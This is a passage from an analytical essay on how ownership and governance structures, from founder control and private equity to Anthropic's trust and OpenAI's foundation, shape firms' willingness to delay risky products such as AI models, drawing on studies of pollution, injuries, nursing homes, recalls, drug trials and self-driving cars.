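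Suppose half of all founders and directors would release a risky model immediately and the other half would wait 12 weeks. Nine-member boards that choose the average of their members' preferred delays would wait six weeks on average, and about 82% of them would wait four to eight weeks. Founders who decide alone would also wait six weeks on average, but each would wait either 12 weeks or not at all. The chance that at least one of four developers would release its model immediately is 94% if founders control them and below 1% if such boards do.

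In this example, founder control leaves the average delay unchanged but makes it far more likely that at least one developer releases hastily. This is bad for the public if one careless release can do enormous harm. The founders who wait 12 weeks may offset some of the added risk if their tests reveal a danger in time to warn the others.

Real boards are less independent than the example assumes. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Van den Steen (2005) in which a leader with a strong vision attracts and keeps employees who share it. In another, by Jiang and Laux (2024), a board lets such a chief executive go ahead even when it thinks the plan is wrong, because the chief executive would be less motivated if overruled. A forceful founder with few votes may therefore get their way almost as often as one with a majority.

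Founders and directors may also hold different opinions on average. Founder control will tend to lengthen delays if ordinary shareholders push directors towards early release, and to shorten them if founders are more ambitious or more confident than the directors who might restrain them. The studies of dual-class companies don't show which case is more common, because they measure value, patents, investment and tenure rather than concern for people outside the company.

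A controller's appetite for risk can also change. In Bauguess and colleagues' sample, some insiders sold at least 2% of the company's equity after it adopted dual-class shares. The volatility of those companies' earnings and share prices then rose from below the industry's usual level to about average. Bauguess and colleagues think insiders became less afraid of risky investments once they had less of their own money in the company. An AI founder who sold shares but kept voting control might likewise become bolder about releasing models.

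The evidence suggests that control gives a founder more choices, but does not show that it makes delay more or less likely in general. A founder with most of the votes can hold back a model that investors want released, or replace directors who object to releasing it. The choice depends on the founder's goals, and a founder who has postponed one model can still release the next one early.

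## Safety choices under different owners in other industries

Records of pollution, injuries and deaths are better evidence than investment figures of how owners treat people outside the company. Several researchers have compared these records under different owners, with mixed results. Private equity firms, for example, use investors' money and a good deal of debt to buy companies that they hope to sell at a profit some years later. They seem to have made restaurants cleaner and workplaces safer, but also to have increased deaths in nursing homes.

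The share of the harm that owners bear also varies. An employer loses working time and may be fined when a worker is injured, but any one polluter loses almost nothing when climate change ruins someone's harvest.

### Pollution

A company's greenhouse gas emissions are a good test of its concern for outsiders, because the whole world shares the damage. Cutting emissions is also expensive, at least for electric utilities, so a company that does it probably isn't just trying to save money. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) studied American companies from 2007 to 2016, using emissions data from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It compared listed firms with private firms owned by private equity and with "independent" private firms, whose owners included farmers and customers.

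Independent private firms emitted about 33% less than listed firms, after adjusting for revenue, assets, debt, equipment, industry, state and year. Among the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. Firms owned by private equity emitted about as much as listed firms.

Without the adjustments, independent private firms emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed firms, partly because more of them were in dirty industries. For electric utilities, Shive and Forster could measure output by electricity generated, which is better than revenue. The gap among utilities was only about a fifth, and it halved when they accounted for the age of the generators. Private utilities' generators were slightly newer, averaging 24.0 years old compared with 26.8. If their owners bought newer generators partly to pollute less, adjusting for age removes some of the effect of ownership.

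Only 8.4% of the firms with emissions data were independent private firms, and in the energy industry the most common kind of these was the cooperative, which its customers own. Those customers may have reasons to run cleaner plants that a founder or a venture fund wouldn't have.

Hart and Zingales predicted that private firms would behave better because their owners feel more responsible for the company's actions. Firms owned by private equity are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since they have a few powerful owners but pollute about as much as listed firms. Among listed firms, Shive and Forster found no difference in emissions when the chief executive also chaired the board. Emissions were about 10% lower when mutual funds owned ten percentage points more of the shares, but the funds may simply have preferred cleaner companies. Firms whose share prices reacted strongly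 to earnings polluted more, as the short-termism theory predicts, but this link disappeared once the analysis included other features of their governance.

Independent private firms also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, although in the closest comparison this held only for court cases. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when plants had to disclose information about their pollution, those owned by listed firms did worse than those owned by private firms, so disclosure did not remove the difference between owners.

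### Injuries at work

Terry found that listed companies which narrowly met their profit forecasts had held back research spending. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for a similar pattern in workplace injuries. Narrowly missing a forecast can sharply lower a company's share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) describes a 22% fall in eBay's share price after the company missed its forecast by one cent.

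Caskey and Ozel found 10 to 15% more injuries and illnesses at companies that met or just beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017), a University of Texas at Dallas press release. If injuries rose only because good business kept factories busy, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most. The companies that met or just beat their forecasts had given employees more work and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. These companies may have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture, and the study can't show that managers knew they were putting workers at risk.

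If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, taking a company private should reduce them. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, examined this with buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace of a bought company with up to five others of similar size in the same narrow industry. Their estimate is essentially

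effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the injury rate at workplaces that private equity bought, and B is the rate at matched workplaces. Zero marks the four years before the buyout, and one marks the four years after. If injuries fall from 6.7 to 5.3 per 100 employees at the bought workplaces and from 6.7 to 6.2 at the matched ones, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.9, because injuries would probably have fallen by 0.5 without the buyout.

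The estimated fall was 0.74 to 1.00 injuries per 100 employees a year, or 11 to 15%. At an average workplace of 448 people, that is three or four fewer injuries a year. The improvement began in the second year, which is plausible if new owners need time to change how people work.

Companies report their own injuries, so the new owners might have discouraged reporting instead of preventing accidents. But government safety inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer problems, and their chance of finding a serious violation fell by more than a fifth.

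Safer workplaces probably made the new owners money. Earlier work by Cohn and Wardlaw implies that a fall in injuries of this size is associated with a 1.2 to 1.6% higher company value. Executives told the researchers that companies collected more information and monitored their operations more closely after a buyout. Injuries fell less where the buyout involved more debt.

It is less clear whether relief from stock market pressure caused the decline. Injuries did fall further at companies that many analysts had followed, or in which fast-trading institutions had held a lot of shares. In a 2018 draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found no decline after buyouts of companies that were already private, and attributed the decline at formerly listed companies to relief from market pressure. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, because these companies also differ in other ways. Private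 equity firms may also have picked companies that were easy to improve, although injury rates at the bought and matched workplaces followed similar paths before the buyouts.

### Restaurants and nursing homes

Fast-food chains allow a better test of whether the new owner causes the improvement. A chain usually owns some of its restaurants and licenses others to independent businesses, called franchisees. Customers can't tell the two apart, but a private equity firm that buys the chain has much more power over the restaurants the chain owns than over the franchised ones.

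*The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) examines 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in Florida. State inspectors check for 58 kinds of problem, including food at the wrong temperature and dirty toilets, and the study used only results from surprise visits. Violations fell by 25% within four years of a buyout, according to a later summary by Bernstein (2016). Most of the improvement was in the violations most likely to make people ill, and it was much larger at restaurants the chain owned directly.

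This comparison makes it hard to argue that private equity only bought chains that were about to improve, because their franchised restaurants should then have improved just as much. Franchisees near a directly owned restaurant did improve later, perhaps because they were competing with it. The new owners made their improvements with slightly fewer employees and lower menu prices. Buyouts led by partners who had run restaurants produced larger improvements than those led by financiers. The study can't show whether private equity would have the same effect on chains it chose not to buy.

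Better hygiene also seems to be good for business. Bernstein and Sheen found that cleaner chains had better customer reviews, and that restaurants whose hygiene got worse were more likely to close.

Private equity had a very different effect on nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay patients in American for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes in 128 deals. The study measured whether patients died during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

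In a simple comparison, deaths rose by about 2% after a buyout. But the nursing homes also began admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients usually go to a nursing home near where they live. In effect, they compared patients who lived close to a nursing home owned by private equity with similar patients who lived closer to other nursing homes. Distance affects which one patients choose but should have little to do with how ill they are. With this method, they found that deaths rose by 11%. If 15 in every 100 patients would otherwise have died, that is between one and two more deaths per 100.

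Other changes at the homes make the result more believable. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. Official quality ratings fell, and patients became less mobile and reported more pain. The harm was concentrated among lower-risk patients, who depend heavily on nursing assistants. The homes employed more registered nurses for the sickest patients and seem to have maintained their quality of care.

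The distance method deals with patient selection, but it doesn't fully account for how private equity chooses which homes to buy. Some homes that it hasn't bought might benefit from a buyout. Every home in the study was run for profit, so the result is about one kind of profit-seeking owner replacing another.

### Debt and product recalls

Buyouts bring debt as well as a new owner. Interest payments at the nursing homes more than tripled, and quality fell mainly at homes with larger debts and other liabilities. Listed and unlisted companies can both borrow heavily, so some apparent effects of ownership may be effects of debt.

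Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious. Bad management might cause both heavy borrowing and bad products, so Kini and colleagues also studied two outside events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found that companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began had more recalls. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a study of China and the United States, describes underinvestment as the likely cause, meaning that a company short of cash cuts spending that would have prevented defects.

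Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they require both a defective product and a company that is willing, or forced, to withdraw it. A company that hides its defects can therefore have a better record than an honest competitor. Kini and colleagues found that recalls were more severe, which suggests worse products, but not every study of recalls supports that interpretation.

In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) treated recalls as failures and found more of them at companies that gave chief executives a larger share of their pay in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero. The link was weaker when the chief executive was a founder. Smith School of Business' *Product Harm Management Before the Harm* also describes research that found founding families protected product quality better when a family member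 was chair or chief executive. Founders may therefore guard their company's name more carefully than hired managers do, though the motive is still to protect the company.

Kevin Mayo and colleagues treat a recall as a choice that managers can put off. In their study of consumer products, companies were 77% more likely to issue a recall during roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure, according to Carrier Management (2022). A new chief executive can blame a defect on the previous one, while one who has been in charge for ten years may have approved the product. American consumer product companies don't have to report when they first learned of a defect, but medical product companies do, and they take about 90 days on average to begin a recall.

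Nobody seems to have compared this delay at listed and private companies, but there is some evidence on what happens when shareholders lose power. Some American states have passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board's permission before suing directors on the company's behalf. Boards usually refuse, and judges tend to accept their decision. The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) reports that these laws made recalls less likely. Fewer recalls could mean better products, but the researchers think managers act less responsibly when they have less to fear from shareholders. The laws were also associated with more innovation. Protection from shareholders may therefore encourage long-term projects while making a company slower to admit that its product is dangerous.

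### Who abandons a weak drug

After each stage of testing, drug developers must decide whether to continue, a choice much like deciding whether to hold back an AI model. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials also test whether it works, and the much larger Phase III trials provide the evidence for approval.

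In a simple version of their model, managers continue to Phase II if

pX − I + b ≥ A

Here p is the chance of success, X is the drug's value if it succeeds, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get by abandoning the drug. The term b is managers' personal benefit from continuing, such as keeping their jobs and using their expertise. It can also stand for excessive optimism.

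Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of being worth $300 million, the trial costs $40 million, and the drug is worth nothing if abandoned. Shareholders would lose $10 million on average by continuing. If managers value the project's survival at $15 million, they will continue anyway. Managers at a large company have less reason to continue such a trial, because they can move the money and staff to another drug.

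As Guedj and Scharfstein expected, young companies with no successful drug took more of their candidates into Phase II within two years, 61.4% compared with 45.3% at established companies. But tumours shrank in only 6% of the young companies' Phase II patients, half the rate at established companies. Only 13.6% of the young companies' Phase II drugs reached Phase III within three years, compared with 34.9% at established companies.

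Young companies with a lot of cash were the least willing to stop developing a drug. They took 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs reached Phase III. Companies with little cash had to persuade new investors to pay for the next trial, and investors were less likely to fund a weak drug. A lack of money therefore helped to stop bad projects among these drug companies, whereas in Kini and colleagues' study it made products less safe.

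The companies were all publicly listed, so the study can't show whether listing matters. Established companies may also have had better drugs because of their longer experience. For AI, the study suggests that a developer with only one important product will find it harder to stop than a laboratory inside a large company such as Alphabet. But a drug that doesn't work eventually loses money for its owners, while an AI model can work very well and still be dangerous. A company that is good at dropping products that fail may therefore be no better at dropping a dangerous one that works.

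### Three self-driving car programmes

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison to AI models because developers release them gradually and can update the software afterwards. The three best-known American programmes had different owners.

Uber was still privately held when one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its owners were mostly venture funds and other private investors, some of whom had pushed out its founder, Travis Kalanick, as chief executive the year before. Federal accident investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off when the computer was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone.

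Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, it put two people in each car and drove more slowly. The company became more careful before its owners changed, since it didn't go public until May 2019. In December 2020 it handed the expensive programme to another developer, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

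General Motors (GM), a listed carmaker without a controlling shareholder, owned about 80% of Cruise by 2023. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities, and in August 2023 it won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet.

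On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country, and its co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. GM cut Cruise's budget, then stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service.

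Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Alphabet still controls it, although outside investors have owned part of it since 2020. Waymo started offering driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in 2020, 11 years after the project began, and did not open the service to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. No regulator had suspended its driverless permits by the end of 2025.

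Waymo has not always paused service over a safety problem. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly broke the law by passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined and updated its software, then issued a formal recall in December.

GM and Alphabet are both publicly listed, so that can't explain why Cruise expanded faster than it could safely manage and Waymo mostly did not. The difference may be that Alphabet's founders can outvote its other shareholders and its advertising profits could pay for many years of testing. But Waymo also started earlier and may have had better technology. Three programmes are too few to separate these explanations.

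Uber and Cruise each stopped after an accident that outsiders could easily see, and regulators then withdrew permission to operate. Ownership may have mattered more afterwards, when Uber and GM had to decide whether to keep funding a programme that was losing money. Both eventually gave up, as many profit-seeking owners would. Alphabet has not faced that choice after a comparable accident.

### When safety pays

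The different results for private equity make more sense if its main effect is to make companies pursue profit more effectively. For an owner who cares only about profit, the value of a precaution depends on how likely customers or inspectors are to notice the danger. Suppose better cleaning costs $1 million a year and a reputation for dirt would cost $4 million. Cleaning is worth the money if customers or inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the dirt, but not if the chance is only 10%. A determined profit-seeker will clean more than a lazy owner who may neglect the cleaning in the first case, and less than one who may continue it out of habit in the second.

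Restaurants are close to the first case. Inspectors arrive without warning, and unhappy customers can easily eat elsewhere. Nursing homes are closer to the second. Relatives can look up a home's rating, but Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that ratings have little or no effect on where patients go. The government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue, and quality fell most at homes that relied heavily on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

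Gupta and colleagues also describe a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta that supports this explanation within the nursing-home industry. Private equity owners made more nurses available in areas where homes faced more competition, and fewer where homes faced little. The type of owner was the same in both areas, but patients in the competitive ones could more easily go elsewhere.

The EPA measures emissions from large power plants almost continuously, but a company that emits more carbon dioxide may lose nothing if no one acts on the data. The lower emissions of independent private firms are therefore the best sign in these studies that some owners care about people outside the company, although the large number of cooperatives makes this uncertain.

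Legal liability can also fall far short of the harm, even when people know who caused it. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively and cause far more harm through addiction and overdoses than they pay for. The study concerns decisions that outsiders find hard to observe or regulate, where managers have the most freedom to harm people.

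Boards and regulators can make such decisions easier to check. Mayo and colleagues propose, among other things, requiring consumer product companies to report when they discovered a defect, as medical companies already do. They also want more boards to have a permanent committee for product quality. Few of the listed consumer product companies they reviewed had one, according to *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021). Astvansh, Wang and Wei argue in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) that negative news coverage encourages voluntary recalls by making managers worry more about their company's reputation.

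AI developers make both kinds of safety decision. Business customers will notice and may leave if a model often gives them wrong answers or deletes their files, so almost any competent owner has a reason to fix those faults. But customers can't easily tell if the developer spent enough time testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If a criminal later uses the model in an attack, investigators may never find out which model it was, whereas Uber and Cruise could hardly deny that their cars had hit someone. A regulator may not even know about a model that the developer uses only internally.

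## Trusts, nonprofits and benefit corporations as guardians of a mission

People an AI model might harm have no vote in the company that makes it, and lawsuits often can't make its owners pay for the damage. A few companies have therefore given power to mission guardians, people whom investors don't choose and who may put a stated mission above investors' returns. Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's are the directors of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only one other company where guardians and investors conflict so sharply, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

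### From objection to delay

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and a guardian thinks it needs three more months of testing. The guardian first has to know about the plan and the evidence of danger, which usually comes from the company's own staff. It then needs some power over the decision. A guardian with a veto can forbid the release. A guardian who can only appoint directors has to persuade them to order a delay, or replace them with people who will. The board can then tell the chief executive to wait, and replace one who refuses.

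A board can't postpone a launch it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the company's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

A guardian can also make it easier for a chief executive to delay deployment voluntarily. In an ordinary company, investors who dislike a delay can elect directors who will replace the chief executive. They can't do this if a guardian appoints most of the board. The guardian may never have to overrule anybody, so counting vetoes would not measure this effect.

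The guardian also has to stay in office for as long as the delay lasts. If investors can dismiss the guardian, they can end a delay that costs them too much. A guardian nobody can dismiss can hold out longer, but its mistakes are also harder to correct.

### What a benefit corporation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. According to its prospectus, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

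Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. In the earlier example, a ten-week delay costs the owners a net $750 million and spares other people $4.75 billion in expected harm. A board could probably defend either waiting or releasing the model.

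Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a company's model might have other grounds to sue. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, while it was still unlisted.

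Benefit-corporation status protects directors who want to delay a release, but it puts little pressure on those who don't. Anthropic gives a similar reason for creating its trust, saying that the legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

### How Anthropic's trust could stop a release

The trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the seven co-founders have a majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of those three seats, and Anthropic had not yet named the third director when Reuters saw an early copy of the filing, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

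The trustees cannot directly veto a model release. The prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they work through advice and their choice of directors. To stop a release against the founders' wishes, they would need all four of their directors to vote for a delay if the other three voted against it. The trustees can remove a director who disagrees with them, but finding a replacement takes time, and the release might be days away.

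The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the following month, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty on 7 October. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For more than four months, therefore, the trust's directors could not have forced a delay that Amodei opposed unless another director joined them.

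Trustees also depend on the company for information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the original arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described it in 2023 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees could ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. loops suggests this was meant to give the trust time to intervene through its directors.

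The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In 2023 they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments. Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

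Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of an AI system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees may be good at judging whether managers are truthful but have more trouble with a dispute between two safety researchers over a test result. They would then have to rely on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

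The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust appears to have given both men their seats. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

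### Who can overrule the trust

A majority of the founders decides how the founders' company votes its special share. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Lichtenberg. The share lapses once the number of founders in the company has been below three for 90 days.

The founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would reduce the total to about 2%. If a delay lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the founders would lose about $1 billion now, but only $200 million after giving the shares away. Their charities would lose the other $800 million, so a founder who cared about the charities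 would still have a reason to avoid the loss.

The rules for overruling the trust have changed since Anthropic was a private company. In 2023, most ways of amending the trust's powers needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend them without it. The required supermajority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues called this power a "failsafe" for investors. Anthropic did not publish the full terms.

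A simple formula shows how well such a rule protects trustees. If an amendment needs a fraction q of the votes, and the trustees' allies hold a fraction f, the fraction of all other votes that investors must win is

x = q / (1 − f)

Suppose q is 75%. If allies hold 10% of the votes, investors need about 83% of the rest. If allies hold 20%, investors need about 94%, and if allies hold more than 25%, investors can't succeed. Founders and staff with large holdings could therefore protect the trust from outside investors, but the trustees would then depend on those founders and staff.

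Since the listing, the founders and employees have mattered even more. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the two groups, acting together, to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that carry no claim on profit and let them vote only on a limited set of matters. The Information reported in September, before the public filing, that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

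If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from ordinary investors than from the people who run the company. Investors who wanted to end a costly delay would need help from the founders, who control the general vote. The founders would in turn need to persuade the employees, many of whom also own ordinary shares and would gain from a higher share price. Employees could still vote against them, since some joined Anthropic because of its mission.

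The trust's own share has no expiry date. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission acquires that share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Replacing most of the board would then normally take at least two annual elections, which would slow a hostile takeover.

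In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Investors can't determine this from the written rules, because the founders and trustees may never have disagreed about a delay that expensive.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI's business fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. It reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Until then, directors had chosen their own successors, and investors had no vote. Even Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, had no seat.

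On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. The board appointed an interim chief executive, then a different one two days later. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the directors resigned.

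Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned after four days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Nobody had the legal power to dismiss these directors, and those who left gave up their seats in negotiations. On paper they were almost completely independent, but this helped them little when the company could have lost its whole workforce.

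Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. An outside law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors may have been trying to protect their ability to oversee safety, even without a particular danger in mind.

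The episode shows how hard it can be to replace a popular chief executive, which a guardian may have to do if the chief executive refuses to delay a model. It isn't direct evidence about delays, because the board didn't order OpenAI to hold back a model. The staff might have accepted a ten-week delay, which is a much smaller demand than accepting a new chief executive.

### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

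In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. On 28 October, the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation's equity and kept control of the corporation's board.

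One of the conditions that bear directly on delay requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. In the ten-week example, they would have to ignore the $1 billion in lost profit, but they could still count what users lose by waiting if they thought serving those users was part of benefiting humanity. Anthropic's directors would have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the mission in the same decision.

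The foundation also has a safety and security committee that oversees safety in model development. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive its safety information. The committee gives the guardians a less drastic option than dismissing the chief executive, because they can delay a single model, for a month, for example, without removing anyone.

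The foundation has its own board, but that board is less separate from the company than it appears. At first, all but one of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards may be reluctant to have the foundation stop a launch they have just approved for the company.

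Investors can't remove the directors of OpenAI's foundation, who still choose their own successors. But the attorneys general must receive notice of major changes in governance, and can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. In 2023, Morley and colleagues said that Anthropic and some of its long-standing stockholders could enforce the purpose of its trust, but mentioned no comparable role for public authorities. OpenAI's guardians therefore have more formal power over a release than Anthropic's and answer to somebody outside the company. However, an attorney general is an elected official with many other duties and may not learn of a dangerous launch in time.

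### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter think people have worried too much that guardians will be timid and not enough that they will be reckless. Guardians answer to nobody, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too vague for anyone to reward them for progress towards it. Guardians may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

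When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

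In July 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because they considered those sales inconsistent with the brand's values. Customers organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and both sides went to court. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream forever, so the directors' decision had the opposite of its intended effect. Fried and Reiter add that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and that the company lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

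OpenAI is their second example. They argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors in 2023, and that the researchers who seemed most safety-minded eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. They think the same risk remains after the restructuring. Anthropic may have avoided it so far because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the guardians, an arrangement they call a "kill switch". They wrote in May 2026, so this refers to the rules before the listing.

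The warning is useful, but it rests on two companies, and neither crisis began with a decision to delay a dangerous product. Some of Unilever's losses probably had other causes, since its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after investors learned of its failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business. Two decades of private compromise at Ben & Jerry's could also be evidence that guardians work, although outsiders can't tell how often the directors changed Unilever's decisions. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

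Ben & Jerry's may be more useful as an example of divided control. Its directors could make an announcement about Israel, but Unilever owned the business and could arrange sales without them. A guardian with a veto over an AI company's releases would be in a similar position if the company could let a partner release its models under license.

### Guardians who do too little

The more common criticism is that guardians will give way to people the company needs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review note, calls employees who own equity "superstakeholders" and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Fried and Reiter cite similar arguments about investors who provide money in stages and can demand concessions before each payment. They also quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who think that public-interest directors without shareholders' support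 have "largely symbolic" influence.

The 2023 crisis also supports this view, since the staff and Microsoft defeated a board that investors had no legal power to remove. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, and that a kill switch makes this more likely. Suppose investors would dismiss the trustees over any delay that cost them more than $2 billion. The trustees could safely insist on a delay costing $1 billion. But they would probably not try for one costing $5 billion, even if it prevented $50 billion of harm to other people, so investors would never have to use the switch.

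Both criticisms can be true of the same guardians. If their only serious power is to dismiss the chief executive, they have good reason to tolerate many small risks and then act drastically when they lose patience. Powers over individual releases, like those of OpenAI's safety committee, should make this less likely.

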